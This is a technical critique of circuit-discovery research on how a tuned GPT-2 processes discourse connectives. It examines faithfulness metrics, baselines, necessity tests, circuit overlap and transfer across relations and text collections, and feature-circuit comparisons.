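Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", in which researchers replace the value on every edge. If the replacement values come from the counterfactual run, the empty circuit is the same as that run, so 0% means the model still answers as it does after "but". Rai and colleagues also use this formula, and Bhattacharyya and Wein's normalised logit difference is the same formula applied to a single patch.

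The tuned GPT-2's average logit differences on CuDR show how far apart the two scales are. The right ending's logit is higher by 7.07 in the original run and by 6.59 in the counterfactual run. Arg2 is the wrong ending in the counterfactual run, so $\Delta L$ there is −6.59.

| Logit difference after patching | Miao and Kan's formula | With the baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| −6.59 (nothing patched) | −93% | 0% |
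| 0 (no preference) | 0% | 48% |
| 3.54 | 50% | 74% |
| 6.36 | 90% | 95% |
| 7.07 (same as the original run) | 100% | 100% |

The conversion is only an illustration, because the averages come from Miao and Kan's accuracy test and differ by relation. Both scales are valid, but a reader who takes 50% on the first scale to mean "half the effect" will underestimate how much of the behaviour the circuit restores.

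### What the CuDR circuits restore

With about 200 edges, the circuits reach a faithfulness of roughly 90%, averaged over the 13 Penn relations. The merged circuits for broader classes, such as comparison, do worse than the relation-specific ones when Miao and Kan patch only a few edges, but catch up by 200 to 300 edges. The 137 edges common to all 13 relations restore less of the behaviour. Patching random edges has almost no effect below 200 edges and begins to help only above 1,000.

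Reason and result are exceptions to this pattern. For both, the merged contingency circuit does at least as well as the relation's own circuit. Miao and Kan note that the model's absolute scores are lower for these relations and suggest that the relation-specific circuits overfit, which is plausible with samples of 32 pairs. But the merged circuit appears to contain only edges that the reason and result circuits share, so the edges found in just one of them seem to add little.

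Miao and Kan tuned GPT-2 large in the same way and repeated the experiment. The curves looked similar, and the larger model needed fewer edges to reach high faithfulness, even though it has more than three times as many in total as GPT-2 medium. With 36 layers of 20 heads, GPT-2 large has about 280,000 edges.

These percentages compare a circuit with a model that chooses the right ending only about 80% of the time. A circuit with 100% faithfulness would reproduce the model's average preference, including its mistakes.

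Beating random edges is also a weak test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, and every circuit beat all 100 random sets of the same number of edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) let researchers make the comparison harder by choosing the kind of random circuit. These random circuits must at least connect the input to the output, which scattered random edges usually don't.

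### The baseline from a name-prediction task

Miao and Kan's more demanding baseline is a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" and should continue with "John". They treat the IOI circuit as a measure of general next-word prediction without discourse reasoning. Its faithfulness on CuDR levels off at around 50%, and they attribute the remaining gap to skills specific to discourse.

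On the figures above, 50% corresponds to a logit difference of about +3.5, so after patching the edges of the IOI circuit, which predicts names, the model on average prefers the ending that fits the original connective. With the baseline subtracted, the IOI circuit scores 74% and the discourse circuits score 95%, which reduces the discourse circuits' lead from 40 points to 21.

For conjunction ("and") and equivalence ("in other words"), the IOI circuit scores about as high as the discourse circuits or higher. Miao and Kan take this to mean that these relations are easier to model. It also means that the faithfulness scores provide no evidence of a discourse-specific circuit for these two relations.

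The IOI circuit may do well because both tasks involve copying earlier text, a name in the IOI task and the start of a listed option in the discourse task. Edges that bring a copied word to the output would help with both. But IOI prompts contain no instruction or list of options, so the IOI circuit wouldn't necessarily include the edges that GPT-2 uses to choose between two options. Those edges may explain part of the discourse circuits' lead.

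A fairer baseline would be a task like the one suggested for checking the 137 common edges, with the CuDR format but no connective. *MIB* includes a task of this kind, with questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and four listed colours. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find it and pick the matching letter. For CuDR, researchers could keep the same passages and options and put "first" or "second" where the connective was:

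- Options: "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed"
- Original run: "Bob is hungry, first"
- Counterfactual run: "Bob is hungry, second"

Researchers would need to shuffle the options so that "first" doesn't always go with the original ending. They would also have to tune one copy of GPT-2 on both tasks, because separately tuned copies might use different edges. GPT-2 small got only 6% of the *MIB* questions right without tuning, so GPT-2 medium would probably need tuning anyway.

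To test this, one could patch the top 200 edges for "first" and "second" in the "so" and "but" runs. If they restored 90% of the CuDR behaviour, the high faithfulness of the discourse circuits would be very weak evidence that GPT-2 computes discourse relations. If they restored only 30%, most of the effect would depend on edges that GPT-2 uses for connectives and not for an explicit instruction to choose an option. Those edges could still implement a simple association between "but" and certain words.

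### Restoring the circuit or removing the rest

Researchers can test a circuit by patching its own edges or by patching all the others, and they can start from either text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* distinguishes the four resulting tests, which look like this for Bob's sentences:

| Text the model reads | Edges that researchers overwrite | Choice if the circuit is right | Property tested |
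|---|---|---|---|
| "but" | the circuit's, with values from "so" | he goes to the canteen | sufficiency |
| "so" | all the others, with values from "but" | he goes to the canteen | sufficiency |
| "so" | the circuit's, with values from "but" | the canteen is closed | necessity |
| "but" | all the others, with values from "so" | the canteen is closed | necessity |

Miao and Kan describe the first test. It is more lenient than the second because a component that receives a patched value recomputes its output and sends it to every later component, including along edges outside the circuit. In the second test, those edges carry fixed values from the "but" run, which means "so" can affect the output only through the circuit.

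An extreme example shows how lenient the first test can be. In GPT-2 medium, the initial residual stream has 409 outgoing edges, one to each of the 384 heads, one to each of the 24 MLP layers and one to the final stream. Suppose researchers propose these 409 edges as the circuit, and the two texts have the same length. Copying the "so" values along these edges gives every component the original text as input, so the model repeats the original run exactly. The circuit scores 100% with 0.5% of the model's edges, although it doesn't show how the model processes the text. In the second test, the score would stay close to its starting value of −93%, because almost none of the effect of "so" could reach the output.

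Heimersheim and Nanda also write that restoring activations identifies a cross-section of a circuit. In their toy model, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring two paths is enough to recover the answer, but researchers have to leave three intact to preserve it when they overwrite everything else.

Miao and Kan's circuits are less empty than the 409-edge example. Their drawings of the contingency circuits show a narrow flow through the early layers that widens from layer 14 onward. Still, a score of 90% doesn't show that the 200 edges form a complete path from the connective to the answer.

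Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the stricter test would make a large difference. The researchers tested Pythia-410m, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 medium and almost the same number of edges. When they overwrote everything outside the circuit, they needed about 3,500 edges to reach 96% accuracy on their copying task, using a slow method that patches edges one at a time to find them. The same number of edges ranked by integrated gradients reached only 9%. These results make it risky to assume that 200 gradient-ranked edges would work on their own, but they don't predict a score for the discourse circuits, because CuDR is a different task and accuracy is a different measure from logit difference.

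### What replaces the missing values

When researchers overwrite the edges outside a circuit, they have to choose the new values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains that replacing a value with one from another text, or with an average over many texts, removes only the information that differs between those texts. For CuDR, this choice determines how much of the task the circuit has to do:

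| Replacement outside the circuit | Information still available outside it | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the same text with the other connective | Arg1, both options, the instruction | The effect of the connective |
| Average over many CuDR prompts | The instruction and the general format | The effects of the connective, Arg1 and the options |
| Zero | Nothing | Everything, including ordinary grammar |

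A toy example in the same paper shows how the right circuit can depend on the choice of replacement values. The researchers examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew how it worked. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The model still works when researchers replace this edge's values with those from another input, but it fails when they replace them with zeros.

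Miao and Kan mention a batch mean, but they report a batch size of 1. The mean of one item is that item's value, so unless they also averaged over tokens, they copied values from the original run.

These choices can change a score a lot. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced values with ones from altered texts, their circuits' accuracy ranged from 42% to 96%, depending on the model. When they used averages instead, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and when they used zeros, it fell to near chance in the larger models. They had selected the edges using altered texts, so the circuits would be expected to do best under that condition.

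The published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small shows similar variation. Its discoverers reported 87% faithfulness when they overwrote whole components with average activations at particular token positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that overwriting edges instead gave a median well above 100%, and that other combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

Testing individual edges instead of whole components can raise or lower a circuit's score. The IOI circuit scored higher when the researchers tested edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite for the edges their circuits shared. When they kept every outgoing edge of each component in this shared core, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping whole components lets more useful information through, but it can also let in the influence of heads that make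 the right answer less likely. Miao and Kan select individual edges, so they should also test individual edges, as they appear to do.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two items are 10 and 0.5, and the patched model's are 9 and 2. The faithfulness scores are 90% and 400%, which average 245%. If researchers average the logit differences before dividing, they get 105%. CuDR is vulnerable to this problem because the model is wrong on about a fifth of the prompts, so some items must have a negative denominator and others probably have one close to zero. Miao and Kan don't say which they did first.

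### Whether the model needs the circuit

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, since the model may have another way to produce the same answer. To test necessity, researchers overwrite the circuit in the original run and see how much of the preference disappears. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call this measure "kill":

$$\text{Kill} = \frac{m(N) - m(N \text{ with } C \text{ overwritten})}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

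If overwriting a circuit left the model with no preference between the two endings, the kill score on the CuDR averages would be 7.07/13.66, or 52%. A score of 100% would mean the model preferred the other ending as strongly as it does after the connective is swapped.

Backup components make it hard to measure whether a circuit is necessary. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name in the IOI task, and others take over when researchers disable them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that overwriting the main heads reduced the logit difference by only 0.14, while overwriting the backups reduced it by 0.74. They also ran many tests in which they held other heads at their normal values so that those heads couldn't compensate. On average in these tests, overwriting the main heads reduced the logit difference by 1.16, and overwriting the backups reduced it by 0.60. A discourse circuit could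 also look unnecessary if other components compensate when researchers disable it.

A large kill score can also be misleading, because the circuit may contain parts that the model needs for every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, heads chosen by one gradient method matched the best methods' kill scores on four of five tasks. But after the subtraction, the score was negative on three tasks, meaning that overwriting the heads damaged the other tasks more than the intended one. For CuDR, the "first" and "second" prompts would be an ideal comparison task. If overwriting the circuit for "so" also stops the model from following "first", the circuit probably includes the components that the model uses to choose an option.

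Miao and Kan don't report overwriting their circuits in the original CuDR runs. Their closest experiment used 100 pairs of statements without a connective, such as "Girls like math" followed by "Boys like sports". They replaced the values in a circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how far the model shifted towards completing that sentence. Comparison circuits reached their full effect with about 50 edges patched and equivalence circuits with about 100, while conjunction circuits had little effect. Miao and Kan conclude that the model tends to read such pairs as contrasts. But if patching these edges can make the model continue a different sentence, the edges must carry information about the text's content as well as any relation.

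Few circuits meet strict standards on all of these points. Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, whether the rest of the model retains any information about the task, and whether every edge is needed. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, though it was still far from a random circuit. The CuDR circuits could easily fail the first test, because a circuit that restores 90% of the logit difference on every item has a high average but scores below the full model every time.

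### What a high score leaves open

The two runs are identical up to the connective. In Miao and Kan's template, the connective comes at the end of the prompt, after the instruction, both options and Arg1. If the score depends only on the first word of each ending, as seems likely, the patches affect only the model's computation at the connective.

A head at that position might attend to "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and to "the canteen is closed" after "but". Patching the edges into this head would move its attention from one option to the other and could restore most of the original preference. The effect would be the same whether those edges carried the identity of the word "so", an instruction not to reverse the polarity of Arg1, or a representation of the result relation.

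Faithfulness can't distinguish these cases, because patching every edge gives 100% for any model that responds to the connective at all. The number of edges needed for a high score varies. A high score for a small circuit shows that the connective's effect passes through only a few edges, but it doesn't show what those edges represent.

The score doesn't show that the model uses Arg1. If a model picked the newspaper's ending after "and" and the generated ending after "so", its circuit would carry the identity of the connective to a few heads that choose between the endings, and it could reach 100%. A model that worked out what Bob's hunger implies before choosing might need more edges and score lower with a circuit of the same size. Miao and Kan suggest that GPT-2 large needs fewer edges because it has a greater capacity for understanding discourse, but it would also need fewer edges if it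 reacted more directly to the connective.

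## Comparing circuits across relations and text collections

A circuit that restores GPT-2's preference after "because" could be specific to reasons, to the newspaper articles used to find it, or to neither. To find out, researchers count the edges that two circuits share. They also test transfer by finding a circuit on one dataset and measuring its faithfulness on another.

### Shared edges and transfer

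If two circuits have 200 edges each and 100 in common, they share half of their edges. Many papers report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. Here it would be 100/300, or 0.33.

Overlap and transfer can diverge because overlap counts every edge equally, while a few edges may produce most of a circuit's effect. Overlap is also the same in both directions, but a circuit for task A can work on task B even when the circuit for B fails on A. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found a correlation of 0.83 between edge overlap and transfer. They still advise against predicting one from the other, because moderate overlap is a poor guide to transfer. For example, one circuit names the country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and another names a category ("diamonds,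 and other"). The Jaccard index for their heads and MLP layers was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it transfer.

Circuits that share few edges can also produce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that predicts the right name in the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, so each also looked necessary. An optimiser that can pick any edges may assemble a route that the intact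 model hardly uses, but the result still shows that low overlap is weak evidence that two circuits have different functions.

High transfer is also easy to overinterpret. When researchers apply the circuit for "because" to items with "so", they copy whatever those edges carry in the "so" run, without inserting anything about reasons. High transfer therefore means that the same edges carry the effect of the connective in both cases, but what they carry may be completely different.

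### From newspaper articles to chat

Miao and Kan took the circuits they had found on the Penn corpus and patched the same edges on items from the other three collections. For each relation in these collections, they used the circuit for the matching Penn relation. For comparison, they extracted circuits directly from each new collection.

The Penn circuits did worse than these dedicated circuits when Miao and Kan patched only a few edges, but nearly as well when they patched about 200. This held for the GUM Discourse Treebank (GDTB), the RST data and the SDRT data. The GDTB and RST annotations cover texts from the same corpus, so they are not independent tests.

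The Penn circuits transferred more slowly at first to the SDRT data, which come from chat between Catan players. With 100 edges, faithfulness was only about 50%, which on Miao and Kan's scale still means that the patched model prefers the original ending on average. Miao and Kan looked at chat items on which the top 30 edges of the Penn circuit failed and the top 30 of the chat circuit succeeded. In one, a player offers clay "because" he or she "think clay is in abundance this game", omitting the subject of "think", which is rare in newspaper articles. Since the gap nearly closes by 200 edges, the Penn circuits may contain most of the edges needed for chat but rank some of them too low.

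These results make it unlikely that the circuits depend on newspaper vocabulary, since a circuit that linked "because" to words about shares and executives should have failed on the board-game text.

The transfer results provide much less evidence that the circuits represent discourse relations across frameworks. Miao and Kan's mapping gives each relation the same connectives in every collection, so a circuit that only carried the identity of "because" to the attention heads that choose an ending would transfer just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to use a different connective for the same relation in the new collection, such as "therefore" in place of "so".

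The prompt, the tuned model and the source of the alternative endings are also the same throughout. The 137 edges common to all 13 Penn relations did about as well on the new collections as the merged circuits for broader classes such as comparison, so knowing a relation's class added little to transfer.

### How much overlap to expect

Miao and Kan also compared the 13 Penn circuits with each other, using the top 200 edges of each. Any two circuits shared between 80 and 120 edges, which is a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.43. If both sets were random, the expected number of shared edges would be

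$$\frac{200 \times 200}{80{,}965} \approx 0.5$$

The observed overlap is 160 to 240 times the chance level, but overlap can far exceed chance and still be small. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared 3,218 distinct circuits from different versions of an analysis. Their average Jaccard index was only 0.14, even though this was about 45 times the chance level, and the paper calls beating chance at this scale "not evidence of much".

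Random selection from all edges is a poor baseline because circuit-finding methods repeatedly select from a small pool. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes 330 circuits extracted from GPT-2 small for one task under different settings. Together they used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Two random sets of 200 edges from a pool of 464 would share about 86, which is within Miao and Kan's range. The pool in GPT-2 medium could well be larger, so this calculation only illustrates how much the baseline matters.

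The discourse circuits have more in common with each other than the circuits for two arbitrary tasks do. Miao and Kan report that the circuit for indirect object identification shares only about 20 edges with the Penn circuits. Hanna and colleagues found that the edge overlap between unrelated tasks was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

The extra shared edges could be used for discourse in general or for the CuDR format, in which the model chooses between two listed options. The name-prediction prompts list no options, so the small overlap between their circuit and the discourse circuits fits both explanations.

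The merged circuits suggest that the format explains the overlap. The four that combine just two relations all contain between 564 and 575 of a possible 1,000 edges. If relations with more similar meanings shared more edges, these numbers should vary. Yet concession and contrast, which are so close that annotators had trouble telling them apart, share 568 edges, only four more than reason and result, which run in opposite directions.

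The choice of swapped connectives doesn't explain the overlap well either. Concession and contrast use the same five swapped connectives, so their circuits should share any edges that respond to those words. "Then" and "previously" have only three in common, but their circuits share slightly more edges. The overlap most likely comes from something all the relations have in common, such as choosing between two options. Extracting a circuit from the "first" and "second" prompts suggested earlier would test this directly. If that circuit also shared around 100 of its top 200 edges with each discourse circuit, the overlap between relations would be almost no evidence about how the model processes discourse.

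Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that researchers can learn little about a task from a shared circuit. They extracted circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers from five models for six tasks, including addition and science questions. With the integrated-gradients method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

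Edges are more specific than whole components, so the problem is probably less severe for CuDR. But Li and Subramani also found that the circuits two methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

### Overlap and transfer in the CuDR data

Within the Penn data, Miao and Kan applied each relation's circuit to the other 12 relations. The correlation between circuit overlap and transfer was −0.007. They suggest that the range of overlaps was too narrow for a correlation to appear. This is plausible because every pair falls in the moderate range where Hanna and colleagues found overlap uninformative.

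The paper reports a positive correlation when applying Penn circuits to other collections (0.44 for GDTB, for example). It concludes that overlap supports transfer between frameworks but not within one.

A correlation of 0.44 means that overlap accounts for about 19% of the variation in transfer. Miao and Kan don't state how many comparisons they used to calculate it. If they used one for each of the 12 GDTB relations, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance, since it would have to reach 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

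If they instead compared every Penn circuit with every GDTB relation, 12 of the 156 comparisons would pair a relation with itself. Matching relations have the same original connective, so their overlap and transfer should both be unusually high, and these pairs alone could produce a positive correlation. The test within the Penn data left such pairs out. Either way, the difference between −0.007 and 0.44 could arise without a special link between frameworks.

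### Changing the prompt or the verb

Bhattacharyya and Wein made similar comparisons for "so" and "yet", using the top 1,000 edges.

| What changes | What stays the same | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt or none | Favourable verbs | 51% |
| Worked examples in the prompt or none | Unfavourable verbs | 33.9% |
| Favourable or unfavourable verb | No worked examples | 60.8% |
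| Favourable or unfavourable verb | Two worked examples per answer | 79.4% |

Two random sets of 1,000 edges in LLaMA-3-8B would share about two edges, so all four overlaps are far above chance. Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret the 51% overlap as a stable core of connections that the model uses whether or not the prompt has examples.

More surprisingly, adding worked examples to the prompt changed more of the top edges than changing the verb did. The examples leave the sentence and its answer the same, while changing "studied hard" to "breaks rules" reverses the right answer after both connectives. The prompt's larger effect is another reason to expect high overlap in CuDR, where the prompt format never changes.

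Part of the difference could be noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that integrated gradients, the method Bhattacharyya and Wein used, can give quite different circuits for two samples of the same data. Bhattacharyya and Wein's dataset is small, and they don't report how much two circuits for the same prompt and verb type would overlap. If that overlap were around 60%, changing the verb would have had no measurable effect in the prompts without examples. They also report no transfer tests, so it isn't clear whether the edges that differ matter for the answer.

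Even a perfect overlap between the circuits for different verb types would be consistent with both a polarity switch and a representation of the relation, because in either case the model could use the same edges to combine the connective with Arg1 for every verb type.

### One circuit for two tasks

Researchers usually assume that a faithful circuit corresponds to one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by extracting circuits from data that mixed two tasks. They used four tasks (indirect object identification, addition, tracking which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence) and three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

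For addition and boxes in Llama, the faithfulness scores, with the baseline subtracted, were:

| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does well on both, but across all the mixtures that Rai and colleagues tried, 88% to 99% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. Its score alone therefore doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism.

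The effect was less consistent under plain attribution patching, the method that Miao and Kan used, and appeared in seven of nine pairs of tasks. In one exception, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, so it effectively captured only addition. A circuit found from mixed data can therefore make two mechanisms look like one, or leave one out.

Rai and colleagues also looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, such as sentences with two or three people, or questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. They paired variants that differed in only one respect, extracted a circuit for each, and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test items.

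| Result | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth scored 0.93. In the indirect object task, replacing names with labels like "Person X" made transfer fail both ways in all three models.

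Some of these failures are small. For one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the margin in one direction was 5.9 percentage points, just above the threshold of 5.3. The threshold also accounts only for the choice of test items. If a different sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit, some failures may reflect an unstable method rather than a different mechanism. In contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for their copying task worked as well on other ranges of inputs as on the range they came from.

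The table also confirms that overlap is a weak guide to whether circuits transfer. Pairs that transferred both ways had almost the same median overlap as pairs that transferred one way. The seven pairs that failed to transfer either way had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same data and 0.026 for random sets. Miao and Kan's relation circuits, at 0.25 to 0.43, overlap no more than these seven pairs do. The comparison is rough because their circuits are a much smaller share of the model, but it shows that two circuits can share half of their top edges and still implement different mechanisms.

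### Merged relation circuits and grouping

Each CuDR relation circuit averages over five swapped connectives, so it is a mixture in Rai and colleagues' sense. It could combine several mechanisms and still restore 90% of the behaviour. It might also miss a mechanism that matters for only one swap, since each swap contributes about a fifth of the pairs. In GPT-2 small, a mixed circuit nearly matched a dedicated one on the indirect object task when that task made up 30% of the data, and fully matched it at 40%.

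One reason to expect less mixing in CuDR is that its circuits are small. Two hundred edges are only about 0.25% of the edges in GPT-2 medium, which leaves less room for several separate mechanisms than the 5% that Rai and colleagues allowed. Their small size also suggests that the swaps share many important edges, though these could again be the edges that choose an option.

The merged circuits for broader classes seem to keep only the edges that the separate relation circuits share. But an edge can appear in the concession circuit because of one swap and in the contrast circuit because of another, and still be included in the merged "comparison" circuit. So high faithfulness for that circuit doesn't show that GPT-2 has a mechanism for comparison.

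Rai and colleagues address this problem by grouping examples before extracting circuits. For each example, they record which edges account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each record to 20 numbers, group similar records with a standard clustering algorithm, and extract a circuit from each group. For comparison, they also extract circuits from random groups.

In GPT-2, the method divided a mixture of name prediction and sequence completion into seven groups, each with examples of only one task, and each group's circuit worked almost exclusively on that task. The method was less reliable at separating variants of a single task. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer both ways, it mostly put the two variants into different groups, and the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs. For the other pairs, it was not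 consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

For CuDR, researchers could pool pairs from all 13 relations and all four collections, group them by their edge scores without using the labels, and then check what the members of each group have in common:

- If the groups follow the swapped connective, the relation circuits are mixtures of responses to particular words.
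- If they follow the text collection, the transfer results hide differences between newspaper articles and chat.
- If they follow the first word of the endings or the position of the right option, the circuits mainly reflect the task format.
- If they follow the relation, this would fit Miao and Kan's interpretation, but it would fit a response to the original connective equally well, because each relation has only one.

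Researchers would then have to test each group's circuit on the other groups and compare the results with those from random groups. They would probably need more of the 27,754 pairs to get stable groups, because Miao and Kan sampled at most 50 pairs for each swap within a relation, while Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per variant.

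## Working out what the parts of a circuit do

A list of edges shows where the connective's effect travels, but not what information each edge carries. Miao and Kan tried to label parts of their discourse circuits by comparing them with circuits for five simpler features of language. For instance, if an edge also matters when the model predicts a pronoun, it may help the model keep track of who a sentence is about.

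### Circuits for five linguistic features

The features were antonymy (opposite meanings), synonymy (similar meanings), negation, modality (words such as "could" and "should") and coreference (two expressions for the same person or thing). Linguists had already identified them as common signals of discourse relations. For each feature, Miao and Kan used short texts that the model should complete with a particular word:

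| Feature | Text | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | The sky was bright, far from | dark |
| Synonymy | The musician composed a tune, a catchy | melody |
| Negation | He expected an easy task, but it was | not |
| Modality | To stay healthy and fit, you | should |
| Coreference | John went to the store because | He |

Patching changes a model's output only if the two runs have different internal values. According to Miao and Kan, the second version of each text had the same context and a wrong target word. If that description is exact, patching between the runs would change nothing, because GPT-2 computes the same values for "To stay healthy and fit, you" whatever word the researchers expect next. Either the contexts differed in some way or the replacement values came from elsewhere, such as an average over tokens.

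Patching finds only edges whose values differ between the runs, so the circuit depends on what is replaced and with what. If "Lisa" replaced "John", the coreference circuit would mostly contain edges that carry gender. If an average replaced everything, the circuit would contain most of what GPT-2 needs to predict a pronoun.

The prompts also don't isolate the features. The negation example contains "but" and the coreference example contains "because", so an edge that responds to a connective could end up in a feature circuit.

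### Which features overlap most

Miao and Kan counted the edges each feature circuit shared with the discourse circuits, and averaged the counts over the relations in each framework. They interpret this overlap as a measure of how much a discourse circuit uses a feature. Modality had the most overlap and coreference the least. Synonymy overlapped more than antonymy in every framework.

Some of the differences between relations make linguistic sense. Coreference overlapped most with Expansion relations, such as example and detail, which often continue to describe the same people or things. Antonymy, a typical signal of contrast, was relatively weak for contingency and temporal relations. The chat data had a different pattern, with less coreference, which Miao and Kan attribute to the shorter texts.

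The results for modality and negation matched expectations less well. Miao and Kan chose modality because modal verbs often appear in conditional sentences, which express contingency, and negation because it often signals comparison. But both overlapped heavily with most relations. Edges that GPT-2 uses for many kinds of prediction would also produce this overlap.

The differences between relations are also modest. Miao and Kan rescaled the overlaps so that each feature's highest value was 1, and the lowest values were around 0.6. To use an invented figure, if coreference shared 40 edges with the relation it overlapped most, it would still share about 24 with the one it overlapped least. Coreference had the smallest overlaps before rescaling, so its link to Expansion depends on relatively few edges.

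Even a large overlap doesn't mean the shared edges do the same job. An edge in GPT-2 medium carries 1,024 numbers at each token, enough to convey different information in different texts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that a name-copying head can carry entirely different signals when the prompt template changes.

Attribution patching already computes how each sender's output differs between the two runs. Researchers could compare this difference for "should" prompts with the difference for "because" prompts. If the two differences point in unrelated directions, the edge probably carries different information in each task.

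Testing whether a feature circuit works on CuDR would also help, because circuits with little overlap can still have similar functions. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half were formal tasks, which test the form of language, such as grammar, and half were functional tasks, which test abilities such as reasoning and world knowledge. The circuits for the formal tasks had little overlap with each other, but they still performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

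Miao and Kan ran this kind of test with the name-prediction circuit but don't report one for the five features. If the modality circuit did no better than the name-prediction circuit, its high overlap would mean little.

### Edges found only in discourse circuits

Miao and Kan also looked for edges among the top 200 that appeared in discourse circuits but in none of the five feature circuits. These edges were concentrated among connections from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20, with none in the lower layers. They conclude that the lower layers capture shared linguistic features, while "discursive abstraction emerges in higher layers". GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so "middle layers" would be more accurate.

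This pattern may arise partly because two circuits are more likely to share edges where there are fewer to choose from. The region contains about 20,600 edges, a quarter of the model's total, while the first eight layers contain about 8,400.

The prompt format may explain more of it. The feature prompts in the table have no instruction or list of options, so edges that help GPT-2 choose between two options would appear only in the discourse circuits. Removing every edge that the discourse circuits share with a circuit for the "first" and "second" prompts would show how many remain.

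The five features also leave out the identity of the connective and whether Arg1 is favourable, the two main cues a model could use instead of computing a relation. Miao and Kan extracted no circuit for either, so an edge that carried only the word "because" would count as discourse abstraction. The opposite error is also possible, because a genuine discourse edge could enter the negation circuit through a prompt with "but".

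Results from other tasks suggest that edges found in only one circuit are often not specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for copying words of different frequencies. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one frequency range appeared in all three repeated extractions, compared with 57–82% of those common to every range. Adding one range's specific edges to the common ones helped with other ranges 81–97% as much as with that range. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules.

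Li and Subramani found something similar for whole attention heads and MLP layers. Disabling the components unique to one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as it hurt that task. Addition was the exception. When its unique components were disabled, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

A comparable result for CuDR would be much stronger evidence than a map of layers. Researchers could overwrite the discourse-only edges and check whether GPT-2 stops following the connective but still predicts "melody" and "should".

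Miao and Kan's drawings also suggest that no single account of the layers fits every relation. The conjunction and equivalence circuits look like an "H", with dense connections near the beginning and the end, whereas the contingency circuits widen from layer 14.

### Missing edges in the chat examples

The comparison between newspaper and chat circuits gives a more detailed view of individual edges. Miao and Kan list four edges that were missing from the top 30 of the newspaper circuit when it failed on two chat items with "because":

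- from the initial residual stream to MLP layer 0
- from MLP layer 3 to MLP layer 7
- from MLP layer 7 to MLP layer 11
- from attention head 19.9 to attention head 21.1

They suggest that the first edge helps the model reason about connectives. The last edge also appears in the coreference circuit, but not in the other four feature circuits.

A link to coreference is plausible for the item about clay, because the player leaves out "I" and tracking who is speaking could help. But the other item, "I don't care who wins now", has a subject. The edge into MLP layer 0 is probably more general than Miao and Kan suggest, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that circuits for subject–verb agreement could fail without it.

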